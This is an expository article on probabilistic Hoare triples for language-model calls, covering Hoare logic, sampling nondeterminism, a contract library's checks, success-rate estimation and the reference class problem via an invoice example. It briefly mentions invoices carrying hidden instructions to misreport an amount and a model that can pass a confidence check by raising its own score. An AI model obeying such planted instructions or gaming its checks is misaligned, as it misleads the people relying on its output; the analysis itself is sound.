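# Probabilistic Hoare triples for language-model computations

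## Hoare triples and language-model calls

A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, states that if the precondition P holds before a piece of program C runs, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. P and Q are conditions on the data C works with. A probabilistic Hoare triple makes the weaker claim that Q holds afterwards with at least a stated probability. In 2025 Claudiu Leoveanu-Condrei attached such a probability to calls to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

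Tony Hoare introduced the ordinary triple, without a number, in 1969. His paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out a small system of axioms and rules for proving that programs do what their authors intend. Alan Turing had proposed in 1949 that a programmer should write down definite assertions that could be checked separately and that together would imply the correctness of the whole program. Hoare made this work on ordinary program text. He wrote the braces around the program, as P {C} Q. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) explains that later authors moved them to the conditions, as {P} C {Q}, because a condition in braces can stand between any two lines of a program as a note of what holds at that point.

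Hoare's own example is a routine that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It keeps a running remainder r and a running quotient q, all the variables are whole numbers from zero upwards, and it begins with two lines:

r := x
q := 0

The sign := copies the value on its right into the variable on its left. After these two lines the following triple holds:

{true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q}

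Every state satisfies the precondition "true". A state is everything that a step can read when it starts, which here is only the values of the four variables. If x is 17 and y is 5, the two lines set r to 17 and q to 0, and 17 = 17 + 5·0.

The rest of the routine is a loop that subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q as long as y ≤ r. With x = 17 and y = 5, r falls to 12, then 7, then 2, and the loop stops with q at 3. Hoare proves that if the routine ends, x = r + y·q still holds and r is smaller than y. If y is 0, the loop never ends, because subtracting y leaves r unchanged.

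Whether the triple holds in that case depends on which of two definitions is used. *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* (2009) gives both. A triple is true under partial correctness if every run that starts in a state satisfying P and ends does so in a state satisfying Q. Total correctness also requires every run that starts in a state satisfying P to end. With the precondition "true", the division routine is partially correct, because the runs with y = 0 never end and so cannot end in a state that violates Q. It is not totally correct, because those runs do not end. With the precondition y > 0 it is both, because r then shrinks on every round until it drops below y. Hoare's own triples express partial correctness. He tells his readers to add the condition "provided that the program successfully terminates", and he counts running out of storage or time among the ways a program can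 fail to do so.

### The rules of sequence and consequence

Two rules let a programmer build triples for large programs out of triples for their parts. Without these rules, each program would need a proof from scratch, which would make triples impractical.

The sequence rule joins two steps. In words, if the first step delivers exactly what the second one needs, then running them in order takes the precondition of the first to the postcondition of the second. In symbols:

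from {P} C1 {M} and {M} C2 {Q}, infer {P} C1; C2 {Q}

The rule of consequence adjusts the conditions at either end. A condition is stronger than another if it implies it, so that it admits fewer states or the same ones. One may always strengthen a precondition (ask for more at the start) and weaken a postcondition (claim less at the end):

from P ⇒ P1, {P1} C {Q1} and Q1 ⇒ Q, infer {P} C {Q}

Hoare's proof for the two-line program uses both. It starts from his axiom for assignment. For a condition to hold after r := x, the same condition with x in place of r must hold before. The axiom gives one triple for each line.

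{x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0}
{x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q}

The condition x = x + y·0 always holds, so "true" implies it, and the rule of consequence turns the triple for r := x into {true} r := x {x = r + y·0}. This triple's postcondition is also the precondition of q := 0, so the sequence rule joins the two triples, with x = r + y·0 as the middle condition M. The result is the triple from above.

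Applying the rule of consequence can also lose information. Since y·q is never negative, x = r + y·q implies r ≤ x, so the triple {true} r := x; q := 0 {r ≤ x} is also correct but less useful. In the lecture notes *Hoare Logic and Variations*, Kfoury (2018) describes the most informative triple as the one with the weakest precondition and the strongest postcondition.

Hoare stresses a practical benefit of triples. If a proof about a large program relies on a subroutine only through its triple, a programmer can replace the subroutine with any other that satisfies the same triple, and the proof still holds.

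### A model call as a step in a program

Unlike an ordinary program, a probabilistic program can end differently when run twice from the same state. Kfoury's example is a step that sets x to 1 with probability 1/4 and to 5 with probability 3/4. The right description of such a step is a map from a starting state to a probability distribution, meaning a list of the possible results and their probabilities.

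A call to a language model is a step of this kind. The state now includes documents and the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input. From the context, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The software that runs the model then samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It appends the token to the context and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the earlier tokens have been appended.

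Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "March" a probability of 0.8 and "May" 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. By convention, temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token.

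Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make the call a deterministic step in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines blog post by Horace He and colleagues, reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different replies. All the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computer arithmetic gives slightly different sums when the order of addition changes, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. The reply therefore depends on other people's traffic, which is not part of the state that the caller can see. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer mattered,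 all 1,000 replies were identical. Callers also can't always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, notes in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) formalizes the idea with a small programming language in which asking a model for a reply is a basic operation. It represents the model as a function that takes a conversation and a possible reply and returns the probability of that reply. A program maps a starting state to a subdistribution over final states, meaning that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the program never ends, so a program whose final states have probabilities adding up to 0.97 runs forever with probability 0.03. Total correctness counts those endless runs as failures,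 but partial correctness does not.

According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that the model's safety classifiers decline still returns HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success, with a field that marks it as a refusal. The call has ended in a state without an answer, so a postcondition that requires an answer is false.

### Why the code of a call does not prove its triple

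Hoare opens his paper with the claim that all the properties of a program can in principle be deduced from its text. This is plainly right for r := x. But a program step might instead send an invoice to a language model and store the reply in a variable called amount, with the postcondition that amount equals the sum payable on the invoice. The program's text contains only an English instruction and a command to send it, and no axiom lets us derive the postcondition from that text. The model's reply depends on billions of parameters set in training, and nobody knows how to derive from them that it will return the sum payable.

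Sampling usually makes the ordinary triple false as well as unprovable. The standard formula gives every token a probability above zero. Some settings cut off the least likely tokens, but a wrong figure remains possible unless they happen to remove every path to one. An ordinary triple must hold for every possible result, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong figure makes it false.

Some triples can still be proved. "The reply is no longer than the limit" is provable because ordinary code enforces the limit. Anthropic's "structured outputs" feature also enforces form, by producing replies in JSON, a common data format, that fit a schema the caller supplies. Unless the model refuses, a programmer can then rely on getting a field with a date and a field with a number, though the number may be wrong. If the precondition admits exactly one state, one can also settle the triple by running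 the model on that fixed input at temperature 0 with the repaired arithmetic and checking the output. This helps little with invoices that have not yet arrived.

A programmer who wants a postcondition about the content of a model's output has to rely on trying the program on a reasonable variety of cases, the habit Hoare hoped proofs would replace. Programmers with that habit believed that a program that passed would always work, but for a model call the claim has to be that the postcondition holds with probability at least p.

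### Some probability

Working with such a p takes a few notions from elementary probability. Suppose a clerk goes through 100 invoices that a model has processed. Twenty of them are scans of paper. The model returned the wrong amount for 10 of the 100, and 8 of those 10 were scans. An invoice drawn at random from the pile then has probability 0.1 of carrying an error. Among the scans alone the figure is 8 out of 20, or 0.4. This is the conditional probability of an error given a scan, and the general definition is

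P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

which here is 0.08 / 0.20. The same system is right 90% of the time or 60% of the time, depending on which invoices one has in mind.

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, which is true exactly when P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B). Errors and scans in the clerk's pile are not independent, since 0.1 · 0.2 is 0.02 but the share with both is 0.08. In Kfoury's example y := x + random(2), the draw is independent of x because random(2) returns 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever x is. If x = 1 with probability at least 3/4 beforehand, then x = 1 and a draw of 2 occur together with probability at least 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/4, so y = 3 afterwards with at least that probability. Kfoury writes this as a triple whose pre- and postcondition are statements about probabilities.

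The expected value of a quantity is its average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the step that sets x to 1 with probability 1/4 and to 5 with probability 3/4, the expected value of x is 1 · 1/4 + 5 · 3/4 = 4, although x is never 4. The probability that the postcondition holds is the expected value of a score that is 1 if the postcondition holds at the end of a run and 0 if it does not.

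### The invoice pipeline

As an example, a small accounting program consists of three model calls. The call *extract* takes an invoice's text and fills in two variables, date and amount. The call *record* writes an entry for the payment system. The call *draft* writes a letter to the supplier that quotes the due date and the amount. The invoice text stays in the state throughout, so the later calls can read it too.

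To state the conditions, let D be the due date printed on the invoice and A the amount payable. D and A denote the true values. The program needs a model because none of its variables is guaranteed to hold them.

| Call | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| extract | The state holds the text of one invoice, with a single due date D and a single amount payable A | date = D and amount = A |
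| record | date = D and amount = A | date = D, amount = A, and the entry schedules a payment of A on D |
| draft | date = D, amount = A, and the entry schedules a payment of A on D | The entry schedules a payment of A on D, and the letter quotes D and A |

Each triple's postcondition matches the next triple's precondition, so if all three held in the ordinary sense, two uses of the sequence rule would combine them into a single triple for the whole program. Its precondition would be a proper invoice, and its postcondition would be a correct entry and a correct letter. An accounts department that cares only about payments could then use the rule of consequence to drop the letter from the postcondition. Joining the triples takes more care when they have probabilities attached.

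Suppose the invoice is for €1,840 and *extract* returns 1,480. The reply is a well-formed number in the right field, so it passes a schema check. But the precondition of *record* is false, so its triple no longer implies anything about what *record* will do. Most likely *record* copies 1,480 into the entry and *draft* copies it into the letter, so the two documents agree with each other but not with the invoice. *Record* might instead take the right figure from the invoice text, which is still in its context, and write a correct entry, but its triple doesn't guarantee this.

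## The notation {Pre} C {Post} [p] and the software it describes

The notation {Pre} C {Post} [p] dates from March 2025, when futurisold (2025) proposed it for calls to language models in the blog post *Taming Uncertainty*. The blog belongs to Claudiu Leoveanu-Condrei, who works at the Austrian company ExtensityAI on SymbolicAI, a Python library for building programs around such calls. He spends only a few sentences on the number p, which "represents the probability that C produces a valid output". He does not define "valid" further or give rules for calculating with p. Most of the post describes software that puts a layer of checks around each model call.

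Leoveanu-Condrei (2025) followed with a short paper in August, *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, which he last revised in November. In it he drops the brackets and writes P_succ instead of p. He cites several older probabilistic logics but uses none of their proof rules, so the meaning of p depends largely on what the software does.

DbC in the title stands for Design by Contract, a method Bertrand Meyer introduced with the programming language Eiffel. The programmer writes down which conditions must hold before a component runs, which must hold afterwards and which must hold throughout, and the program can check them as it runs. Greiner, Bühlmann and colleagues note that developers rarely use the method because it is laborious.

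Unlike a proof of a Hoare triple, which covers all runs in advance, a run-time test covers only the run that has just happened. The number p is a forecast made before the run. If the output then passes the test, the tested condition holds for that output with certainty.

### The contract layer, step by step

To put the call *extract* from the invoice pipeline under a contract, a programmer writes a Python class with one data type for the input (the invoice text) and one for the output (a date and an amount), and puts the line @contract above the class. The library then wraps a series of checks around the class's main method, forward. ExtensityAI's *Contracts*, the library's documentation, lists the steps and the default settings.

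The library first checks the input's type. It raises an error immediately if the type is wrong, but it accepts any text where text is expected, including a delivery note or a poem.

The next part is the precondition, a method named pre. It inspects the input and raises an error with an explanatory message if something is wrong. By default, the contract then fails. If the programmer switches on repair for inputs, the library instead prompts the model with the message to correct the input. This is risky for invoices because the model may supply a due date if pre requires one and the invoice has none. Leoveanu-Condrei mentions default values as one way to fill a field. The repaired input then satisfies the precondition, but the supplier's invoice still has no due date.

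An optional step, act, can transform the input before it reaches the model. For invoices, it might remove the pages of terms and conditions. In the documentation's example, it selects the sentences that share the most words with a user's question.

The library then prompts the model for an output of the declared type. The prompt contains a fixed instruction, the input and the programmer's descriptions of the output fields, such as "total payable including tax". These descriptions also serve as documentation for human readers.

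A method named post tests the result. It receives only the output, but a postcondition like amount = A relates the output to the invoice. The programmer therefore has to save the invoice text in an earlier step so that post can look it up.

If post raises an error, the library sends the message back to the model and asks for a corrected output. By default it retries up to five times, with growing pauses between attempts. According to the paper, the accumulated history of error messages keeps the model from repeating its mistakes. But ExtensityAI documents this history as off by default, so the model sees only the latest message, since a long list of past errors might confuse it. The programmer can also use a different model for the repairs.

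The library runs the `forward` method last, whether or not the contract succeeded. The method can read a flag, `contract_successful`, and the checked output, `contract_result`. It normally returns the checked output, but if the contract failed, it can return a default value or raise the stored error. The caller receives whatever `forward` returns. The library checks only the type of this final value, and skips that check in "graceful" mode.

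So the value that reaches the rest of the program may never have passed `post`. In an example from the documentation, a question-answering class requires a "coverage score" of at least 0.6. This score is the model's own estimate of how much of its answer the cited evidence supports. If the contract fails, `forward` returns an apology with a coverage score of 0.0, which `post` would have rejected.

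An apology does little harm in a chat window, but in the invoice pipeline, *record* would write a payment entry for a fallback amount of €0. It would be safer for forward to raise the error and stop the pipeline, which the library allows. The futurisold post instead recommends returning a valid but empty object, and in the paper Leoveanu-Condrei considers it an advantage that a failed contract never stops the system.

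C therefore includes the first generation and every repair, so p for a contract with five retries can be much higher than p for a single call to the same model.

### How the paper estimates the number

Each run of a contract either succeeds or fails. Leoveanu-Condrei estimates P_succ as the share of successes in N independent runs:

P_succ = (1/N) · Σ 1[all contract predicates pass]

A predicate is a yes-or-no test, and the term after the Σ is 1 for a run that passes every test and 0 otherwise. If *extract* passes every test in 188 of 200 runs, the estimate is 0.94.

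The post defines p as the probability of a valid output, but the formula counts outputs that the tests accept. The two agree only if the tests accept exactly the valid outputs. The formula also doesn't specify which inputs to use. Running *extract* 200 times on one invoice measures something different from running it once on each of 200 invoices.

Read literally, "all contract predicates" also includes the tests in pre, which makes the formula count rejected inputs as failures. Suppose 20 of 200 files are delivery notes, which pre rejects, and 171 of the 180 real invoices pass every test. The formula gives 171/200, or about 0.86. But a Hoare triple covers only runs that satisfy its precondition, so p should be the conditional probability of success given an invoice, 171/180 = 0.95.

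To report on a postcondition that consists of six tests, one can sort the tests into groups, measure how often each group passes and multiply the rates. The paper's examples of groups are "class existence, index validity, and cluster reduction". Multiplying is correct if the groups are independent. Leoveanu-Condrei treats them as independent "even though dependencies may exist" and calls the result an approximation.

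Multiplying the two pass rates can give a figure that is too low or too high. Suppose 90 of 100 invoices pass the tests on the date, and 90 pass the tests on the amount. The product is 0.81. If the same ten blurred scans fail both, the share of invoices that pass both is 0.90. If ten invoices fail on the date and ten others on the amount, it is 0.80.

Leoveanu-Condrei wants to use these figures to compare agents, but multiplying the pass rates can rank the worse agent higher. Suppose a second agent passes each group for 92 invoices in 100 and never fails both groups on the same invoice. Its product is about 0.85, against 0.81 for the agent with the blurred scans, but it satisfies the whole contract for only 84 invoices in 100, against 90 for the first agent.

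The shortcut also saves little work, because anyone who runs both groups of tests on the same 100 outputs can count the outputs that passed both.

### A contract that accepts an empty answer

The post's worked example extracts "triplets" from the terms of service of the social network X. A triplet is two things and a relation between them, such as "X, collects, personal data". The program splits the document into passages, prompts the model for the triplets in each passage and collects them. It also gives the model an ontology, a list of the permitted kinds of things and relations. The ontology in the full code has 16 kinds of things and 20 relations. Leoveanu-Condrei posted that code on GitHub, under the username leoveanv, in *(e.g.) symai contract*.

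The precondition in this code always returns True. The postcondition returns True if there are no triplets. Otherwise it goes through the triplets and raises an error if any has a confidence score below 0.7. The full triple is therefore:

{true} C {there are no triplets, or each has a confidence of at least 0.7} [p]

The model assigns the confidence score itself. If it omits the score, the data type fills in 1.0, the highest possible value. Nothing in post compares a triplet with the passage or the ontology, although the model is instructed to respect both. A triplet saying that each user owns X would pass with a score of 0.9, and so would a triplet with a relation that isn't on the list.

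The repair step makes this worse. When a score is too low, the model receives a message that the score must be above 0.7 and that the model should extract meaningful relationships. The model can then satisfy the contract either by finding better triplets or by writing a higher score next to the old ones.

A p of 0.99 here would mean that the model almost always returns data in the right format and either reports enough confidence or finds nothing. It would not be evidence that the triplets are true. A program that returned nothing for every passage would reach p = 1.

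Failures are also hard to detect from outside. If the contract fails, forward returns an object without triplets, which would have passed post. The main program treats this object exactly like the result for a passage with nothing to extract.

The example shows that p is only as informative as the postcondition. A demonstration isn't a fair basis for judging the whole approach, though, because contracts can contain much better tests. For *extract*, a programmer could require that the amount appear somewhere in the invoice text, which would catch 1,480 in place of 1,840. ExtensityAI warns users that unless they write tests for the content, the contract checks only the form of the output and may return placeholder values.

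Neither the post nor the paper gives a measured success rate. In the post, Leoveanu-Condrei runs the triplet example with two models, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and a compressed model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and links to the results, but he does not state how often either model fulfilled the contract. The paper presents the estimator but reports no experiment. To estimate p, users have to record the `contract_successful` flag over many runs themselves. The statistics the library collects are mostly about time.

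### Functional equivalence

According to the post, two agents that satisfy the same contract are functionally equivalent, at least with respect to that contract. One could then replace one language model with another, or with a rule-based program, and the application should still work. In the paper, an agent is a bundle of models, instructions, settings, data types and contracts. Equivalent agents differ only in P_succ, in their costs and in their "potential", by which Leoveanu-Condrei means their capacity to satisfy more and more complex conditions.

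This applies Hoare's point about replacing subroutines to agents, but with probabilities the replacement works in only one direction. If the accounts department needs *extract* to succeed with probability at least 0.95, an agent with 0.99 can replace one with 0.96, but an agent with 0.90 can't. So it seems odd to call agents equivalent when they differ in P_succ, because the success probability is part of what a probabilistic triple specifies.

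The agents may also make different mistakes. Suppose the contract for *extract* requires a real calendar date and an amount that appears in the invoice text. Agent A passes in 99% of runs, but it sometimes reads 03/04 as 4 March when the supplier means 3 April. Agent B passes in 96% of runs, but it sometimes returns the subtotal before tax. Both wrong outputs satisfy the contract. The company occasionally pays a month early if it uses A, and occasionally pays too little if it uses B, which leads the supplier to contact it.

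The paper models this idea on observational equivalence, a notion from programming language theory. Roughly, two programs are observationally equivalent if replacing one with the other inside any larger program never changes how the larger program behaves. A and B are not equivalent in this sense, because the payment entries differ.

The claim is true only with the Qualifier "with respect to those contracts", which makes it close to a definition, since agents that pass the same tests are equivalent as far as those tests go. A careful triplet extractor and a program that always returns nothing are equivalent under the triplet contract. Leoveanu-Condrei could answer that they differ in potential, since the second would fail any contract that requires at least one triplet. That is true, but until somebody writes the stricter contract, an engineer who swaps one agent for the other gets no warning.

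### What the author left open

The post closes with six questions. The first is how to formalize the probabilistic side of contracts and perhaps calculate a given contract's probability of success across several models. futurisold also asks whether contracts can hallucinate. The triplet example suggests they can, since its only test of content checks a number that the model made up. The other four questions are about the life cycle of a contract, protection against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, a standard file format, and a place for developers to share contracts.

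The paper answers the first question only in part. Its estimator measures how often a contract succeeds, but the paper gives no rule for combining the estimates for two consecutive calls and no account of how far an estimate from N runs may be off. Leoveanu-Condrei notes that the quality of the model limits the quality of the checks, that low temperatures may exclude valid solutions, and that contracts can be too strict or too loose. He also concedes that the contracts lack formal guarantees about the correctness of the type system, although he writes of "verifiable guarantees" in his conclusion.

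He plans to close this gap with Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The plan covers the consistency of contracts, the preservation of types when agents work together, and probabilistic bounds on how often contracts succeed under various conditions. Lean could check a proof that certain bounds for single calls imply a bound for the whole pipeline, but it could not supply the bound for *extract* itself, which depends on how a particular model processes invoices. So far, the only way to find that out is to run the model.

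## What the bracketed number is a probability of

futurisold defines p as the probability that C produces a valid output, but he doesn't say what varies between runs. The model may answer the same invoice differently each time, and the invoice may also change. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) treats 496 model calls in open-source agent programs as the C of a Hoare triple. It mentions both kinds of variation, noting that a call behaves differently across runs and that its input can steer it.

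To separate the two kinds of variation, let f(s) be the probability that C, started in state s, ends in a state that satisfies Post. For *extract*, s contains the text of one invoice, and f(s) is the probability that the model returns that invoice's due date and amount. The number p can then have four meanings.

On the fixed-prompt reading, p is f(s) for a single state s, and only the model's sampling varies. Garby and colleagues describe model calls this way, with each reply drawn from the model's distribution given the conversation so far.

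On the worst-case reading, f(s) ≥ p for every state s that satisfies Pre, so the bound must hold for each admissible invoice separately.

On the average reading, the inputs also have probabilities. Let w(s) be the probability that the next input puts C into state s, where every s satisfies Pre. Then the claim is

Σ w(s) · f(s) ≥ p

which is the probability of success if one first draws an invoice and then runs the model on it.

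On the belief reading, p is a particular person's degree of belief that the next run will produce a valid output. Bets are a common way to measure such a belief. A clerk's degree of belief is 0.9 if she considers €0.90 a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if the output is valid.

A worst-case bound is also a bound on the average, whatever the weights are, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it. If the clerk knows f(s) for every invoice but not which invoice comes next, her degree of belief should be the average of f(s), weighted by how likely she considers each invoice.

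### Two models with the same average

Suppose one model is right with probability 0.9 on every invoice. I will call it the erratic model.

 A second model, the consistent one, is always right on 90% of invoices and always wrong on the other 10%.

| Reading | Erratic model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.9 for every invoice | 1 or 0, depending on the invoice |
| Worst case | 0.9 | 0 |
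| Average, all invoices equally likely | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Belief of someone who knows the model but not the next invoice | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Running each model once on each of 200 invoices gives about 180 successes for both, so this test can't distinguish them. Running each model twice on each of 100 invoices shows the difference. The erratic model will be right both times on about 81 invoices, right once on 18 and wrong both times on 1. The consistent model will be right both times on 90 and wrong both times on 10. A second attempt would therefore correct most of the erratic model's failures and none of the consistent model's.

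The difference also matters to suppliers. With the erratic model, every supplier occasionally gets a wrong payment, while with the consistent model, a supplier whose layout the model can't read gets one every month. But the consistent model is easier to fix, because changing the precondition can't help the erratic one. If somebody finds out that the tenth it gets wrong are the invoices with handwritten totals, they can add "no handwritten total" to Pre, which raises the worst case from 0 to 1.

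### The rule of consequence

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, build a Hoare logic on the worst-case reading. They attach a number β to each triple, which corresponds to 1 − p. A triple is valid if, from every state that satisfies the precondition, the postcondition fails with probability at most β. Their logic keeps the rule of consequence and also lets one raise β at any time. With p in place of β, the rule is:

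from P ⇒ P1, {P1} C {Q1} [p1], Q1 ⇒ Q and p ≤ p1, infer {P} C {Q} [p]

Every state that satisfies P also satisfies P1, so from each of these states C reaches Q1 with probability at least p1. Every result that satisfies Q1 also satisfies Q, so C reaches Q with probability at least p1 too.

The rule of consequence fails if the bracketed number is an average over inputs. Suppose 95% of a company's invoices are in English and 5% in German, and *extract* succeeds on 98% of the English ones and 40% of the German ones. The average is 0.95 · 0.98 + 0.05 · 0.40 = 0.951. Because "German invoice" is a stronger precondition than "invoice", the rule would let us claim 0.951 for German invoices too, but the true figure is 0.40.

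Weakening the postcondition or lowering p is still safe. Strengthening the precondition can make a true triple false, because it removes invoices from the average, and those may be the ones that kept it high.

If the narrower class makes up a known share c of all inputs, one can still derive a weaker bound. Failures in that class make up at most 1 − p of all inputs, so its failure rate is at most (1 − p)/c and its success rate is at least 1 − (1 − p)/c. For English invoices this gives 1 − 0.049/0.95, or about 0.948. For German invoices it gives 1 − 0.049/0.05 = 0.02, which is too low to be of much use.

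This undermines the practical benefit Hoare stressed, which is that a programmer can rely on a subroutine knowing only its triple. If a branch office in Munich installs *extract* because of the 0.951, it will get wrong results for most of its invoices, even though no one made a false claim about the program.

### Why not always use the worst case?

Barthe and colleagues can prove worst-case bounds because they know the distributions their programs draw from. Some of these programs protect people's privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes large deviations exponentially rare, to a number. When the distribution has scale 1, the noisy number is within 3 of the true one with probability at least 0.95, whatever the true number is.

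Nobody has such a formula for a model call. The precondition of *extract* also admits some very difficult texts, such as an invoice with 400 pages of line items, or one in which a supplier has hidden an instruction to report a higher amount. If *extract* has a success probability of 0.01 on even one admissible invoice, the worst-case p for the whole class is at most 0.01.

Tests can't establish a worst-case bound unless they cover every admissible input. After succeeding on all 10,000 test invoices, a model may still fail every time it runs on the next one. So a p that comes from a test set is almost always an average, even if it appears next to a precondition as though it applied to every state.

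The worst-case reading is still the right one when someone with an interest in the outcome chooses the input. The logic of Barthe and colleagues covers programs in which an adversary picks the next input after seeing earlier outputs. An average over last year's invoices guarantees nothing about an invoice that a supplier has worded to mislead the model.

### One invoice, several classes

Suppose a clerk wants to know how likely *extract* is to be right on one new invoice. In the company's records, *extract* was right on 951 of 1,000 invoices, including 20 of the 50 German ones and 198 of the 200 one-page ones. The new invoice is German and one page long, and none of the 1,000 was both. The probability that *extract* is right on it is 0.951 if she considers it as an invoice, 0.40 as a German invoice and 0.99 as a one-page invoice.

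Her choice determines whether she should check the invoice by hand. If a check costs €2 and an unnoticed error costs €50 on average, checking pays off when the probability of failure is above 0.04, so she should check if she goes by language but not if she goes by length.

This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises when one can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on the classification. Philosophers usually raise it against frequentism, which defines a probability as the share of cases in some class in which a thing happens, and so requires choosing the class first.

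Hájek argues that versions of the rival views have the same problem. On the subjectivist view, a probability is a degree of belief, and the clerk can set hers at 0.40, 0.951 or 0.99 without contradicting herself or, it seems, choosing a class. But a number she can pick freely is a poor guide to whether she should check the invoice. If the view also requires her beliefs to match known frequencies, she has to choose a class. Hájek calls the accounts that escape the problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on the probabilities.

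*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief instead of tendencies in the world doesn't remove the difficulty. We would still need to know which objective facts should constrain the belief, so the clerk still has to make the choice even if p is a degree of belief.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, use an older puzzle as an illustration. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 are boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33, depending on whether he is classed with everyone at the rodeo, the scouts or the Canadians. If the figures are exact counts, however, Alfred must have paid, because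 otherwise nine other scouts and two other Canadians paid, which is 11 people. The puzzle therefore works only if the figures are estimates. The clerk's records don't allow a similar deduction about her new invoice.

### Replies to the problem

Hájek splits the problem into two questions. The first is what *the* probability of the event is. He answers that probability is always relative to a condition, and that conditional probability should be the basic notion rather than defined as P(A and B) divided by P(B). The second is which conditional probability a person should act on, and he concedes that this question remains open.

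Probabilistic triples fit the first answer well because p always comes with a precondition. If p is read as an average, the triples with 0.951, 0.40 and 0.99 can all be true, and the clerk still has to choose among them.

On the worst-case reading, she doesn't. If 0.40 were a lower bound for every German invoice and 0.99 a lower bound for every one-page invoice, both would hold for an invoice of both kinds, and she could simply use the higher one:

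from {P1} C {Q} [p1] and {P2} C {Q} [p2], infer {P1 and P2} C {Q} [max(p1, p2)]

She has only these two averages, which are compatible with any success rate on one-page German invoices if such invoices are rare enough.

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable data. This rules out "invoice", but it doesn't decide between "German" and "one page", since neither class contains the other. Wesley Salmon asked for classes so uniform that no further division would change the probability. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can find or verify such classes with finite data.

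A blog post from the University of Kent describes a more practical proposal, which Edward Cheng made for lawyers in 2009. He treats the choice of a class as a choice between statistical models, for which statisticians already have criteria. One of these is Akaike's Information Criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of success rates estimated, and L is the probability of the recorded results given those rates. A lower AIC is better, and the term 2k penalizes divisions that are too fine. For the company's records, the AIC is about 393 with a single rate for all invoices, 384 with separate rates by length, and 258 with separate rates by language. The clerk should therefore use 0.40 and check the invoice.

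This gives her a consistent method, but she can't use it to determine whether the German rate applies to one-page invoices, because all the German invoices in the records were longer. Knowing why *extract* fails on them would help. If it misreads the German way of writing amounts, in which 1.840,00 means 1,840, then length is irrelevant and 0.40 is about right. If it copies the subtotal that German invoices often carry over from one page to the next, then it probably won't fail on a one-page invoice.

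Roth and Tolbert's own reply applies to organizations that make many predictions. Suppose two predictors assign each invoice a probability that *extract* will succeed on it, one based on the invoice's language and the other on its length. We can test a predictor on any class of invoices by comparing its average prediction with the success rate in that class. Suppose the two figures are within 0.025 of each other for both predictors on every class anyone has thought of, but the predictors still differ from each other by more than 0.05 on at least 5% of invoices.

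We can sort the disagreements into two groups according to which predictor gives the higher number. One group contains at least half of the disagreements. In that group, the average predictions are more than 0.05 apart, so at least one of them is more than 0.025 from the actual success rate. Correcting that predictor lowers its mean squared error. Since this error can't fall below zero, the process must stop, and it stops only when the predictors rarely disagree. Roth and Tolbert estimate that with a starting error of at most 0.1, about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases are enough to make two predictors agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases.

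This works for a company that processes thousands of one-page German invoices. If it receives one a year, the group is too small for the procedure to examine, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for individual cases.

A model call differs from the usual examples in that it can be repeated on the same case. An insurer can't observe a customer's next year 200 times to count how often she dies, but the clerk can run *extract* 200 times on the same invoice, and the share of correct results estimates f(s) for that invoice. However, the clerk needs the right date and amount to recognize a correct result, and once she has them she no longer needs *extract*. Without them, she can only count how often the replies agree. Agreement doesn't show that the replies are correct, because the consistent model gives the same reply every time, even on the invoices it gets wrong.

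### Temperature zero

At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, f(s) is either 1 or 0 for every invoice if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Suppose the whole reply is a month, and the model gives "March" a probability of 0.8 and "May" 0.2. Going from temperature 1 to temperature 0 raises the probability of success from 0.8 to 1 if March is right, but lowers it from 0.2 to 0 if May is right. So the average can improve while the worst case drops to 0. At temperature 0, an average of 0.951 means that about 5% of invoices fail on every attempt.

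In practice, replies at temperature 0 may still vary with the load on the server. In the experiment from September 2025, the same request produced 80 different replies. Thinking Machines points out that the server is deterministic in the sense that it would return the same replies to the same set of simultaneous requests, but the caller sees only their own request.

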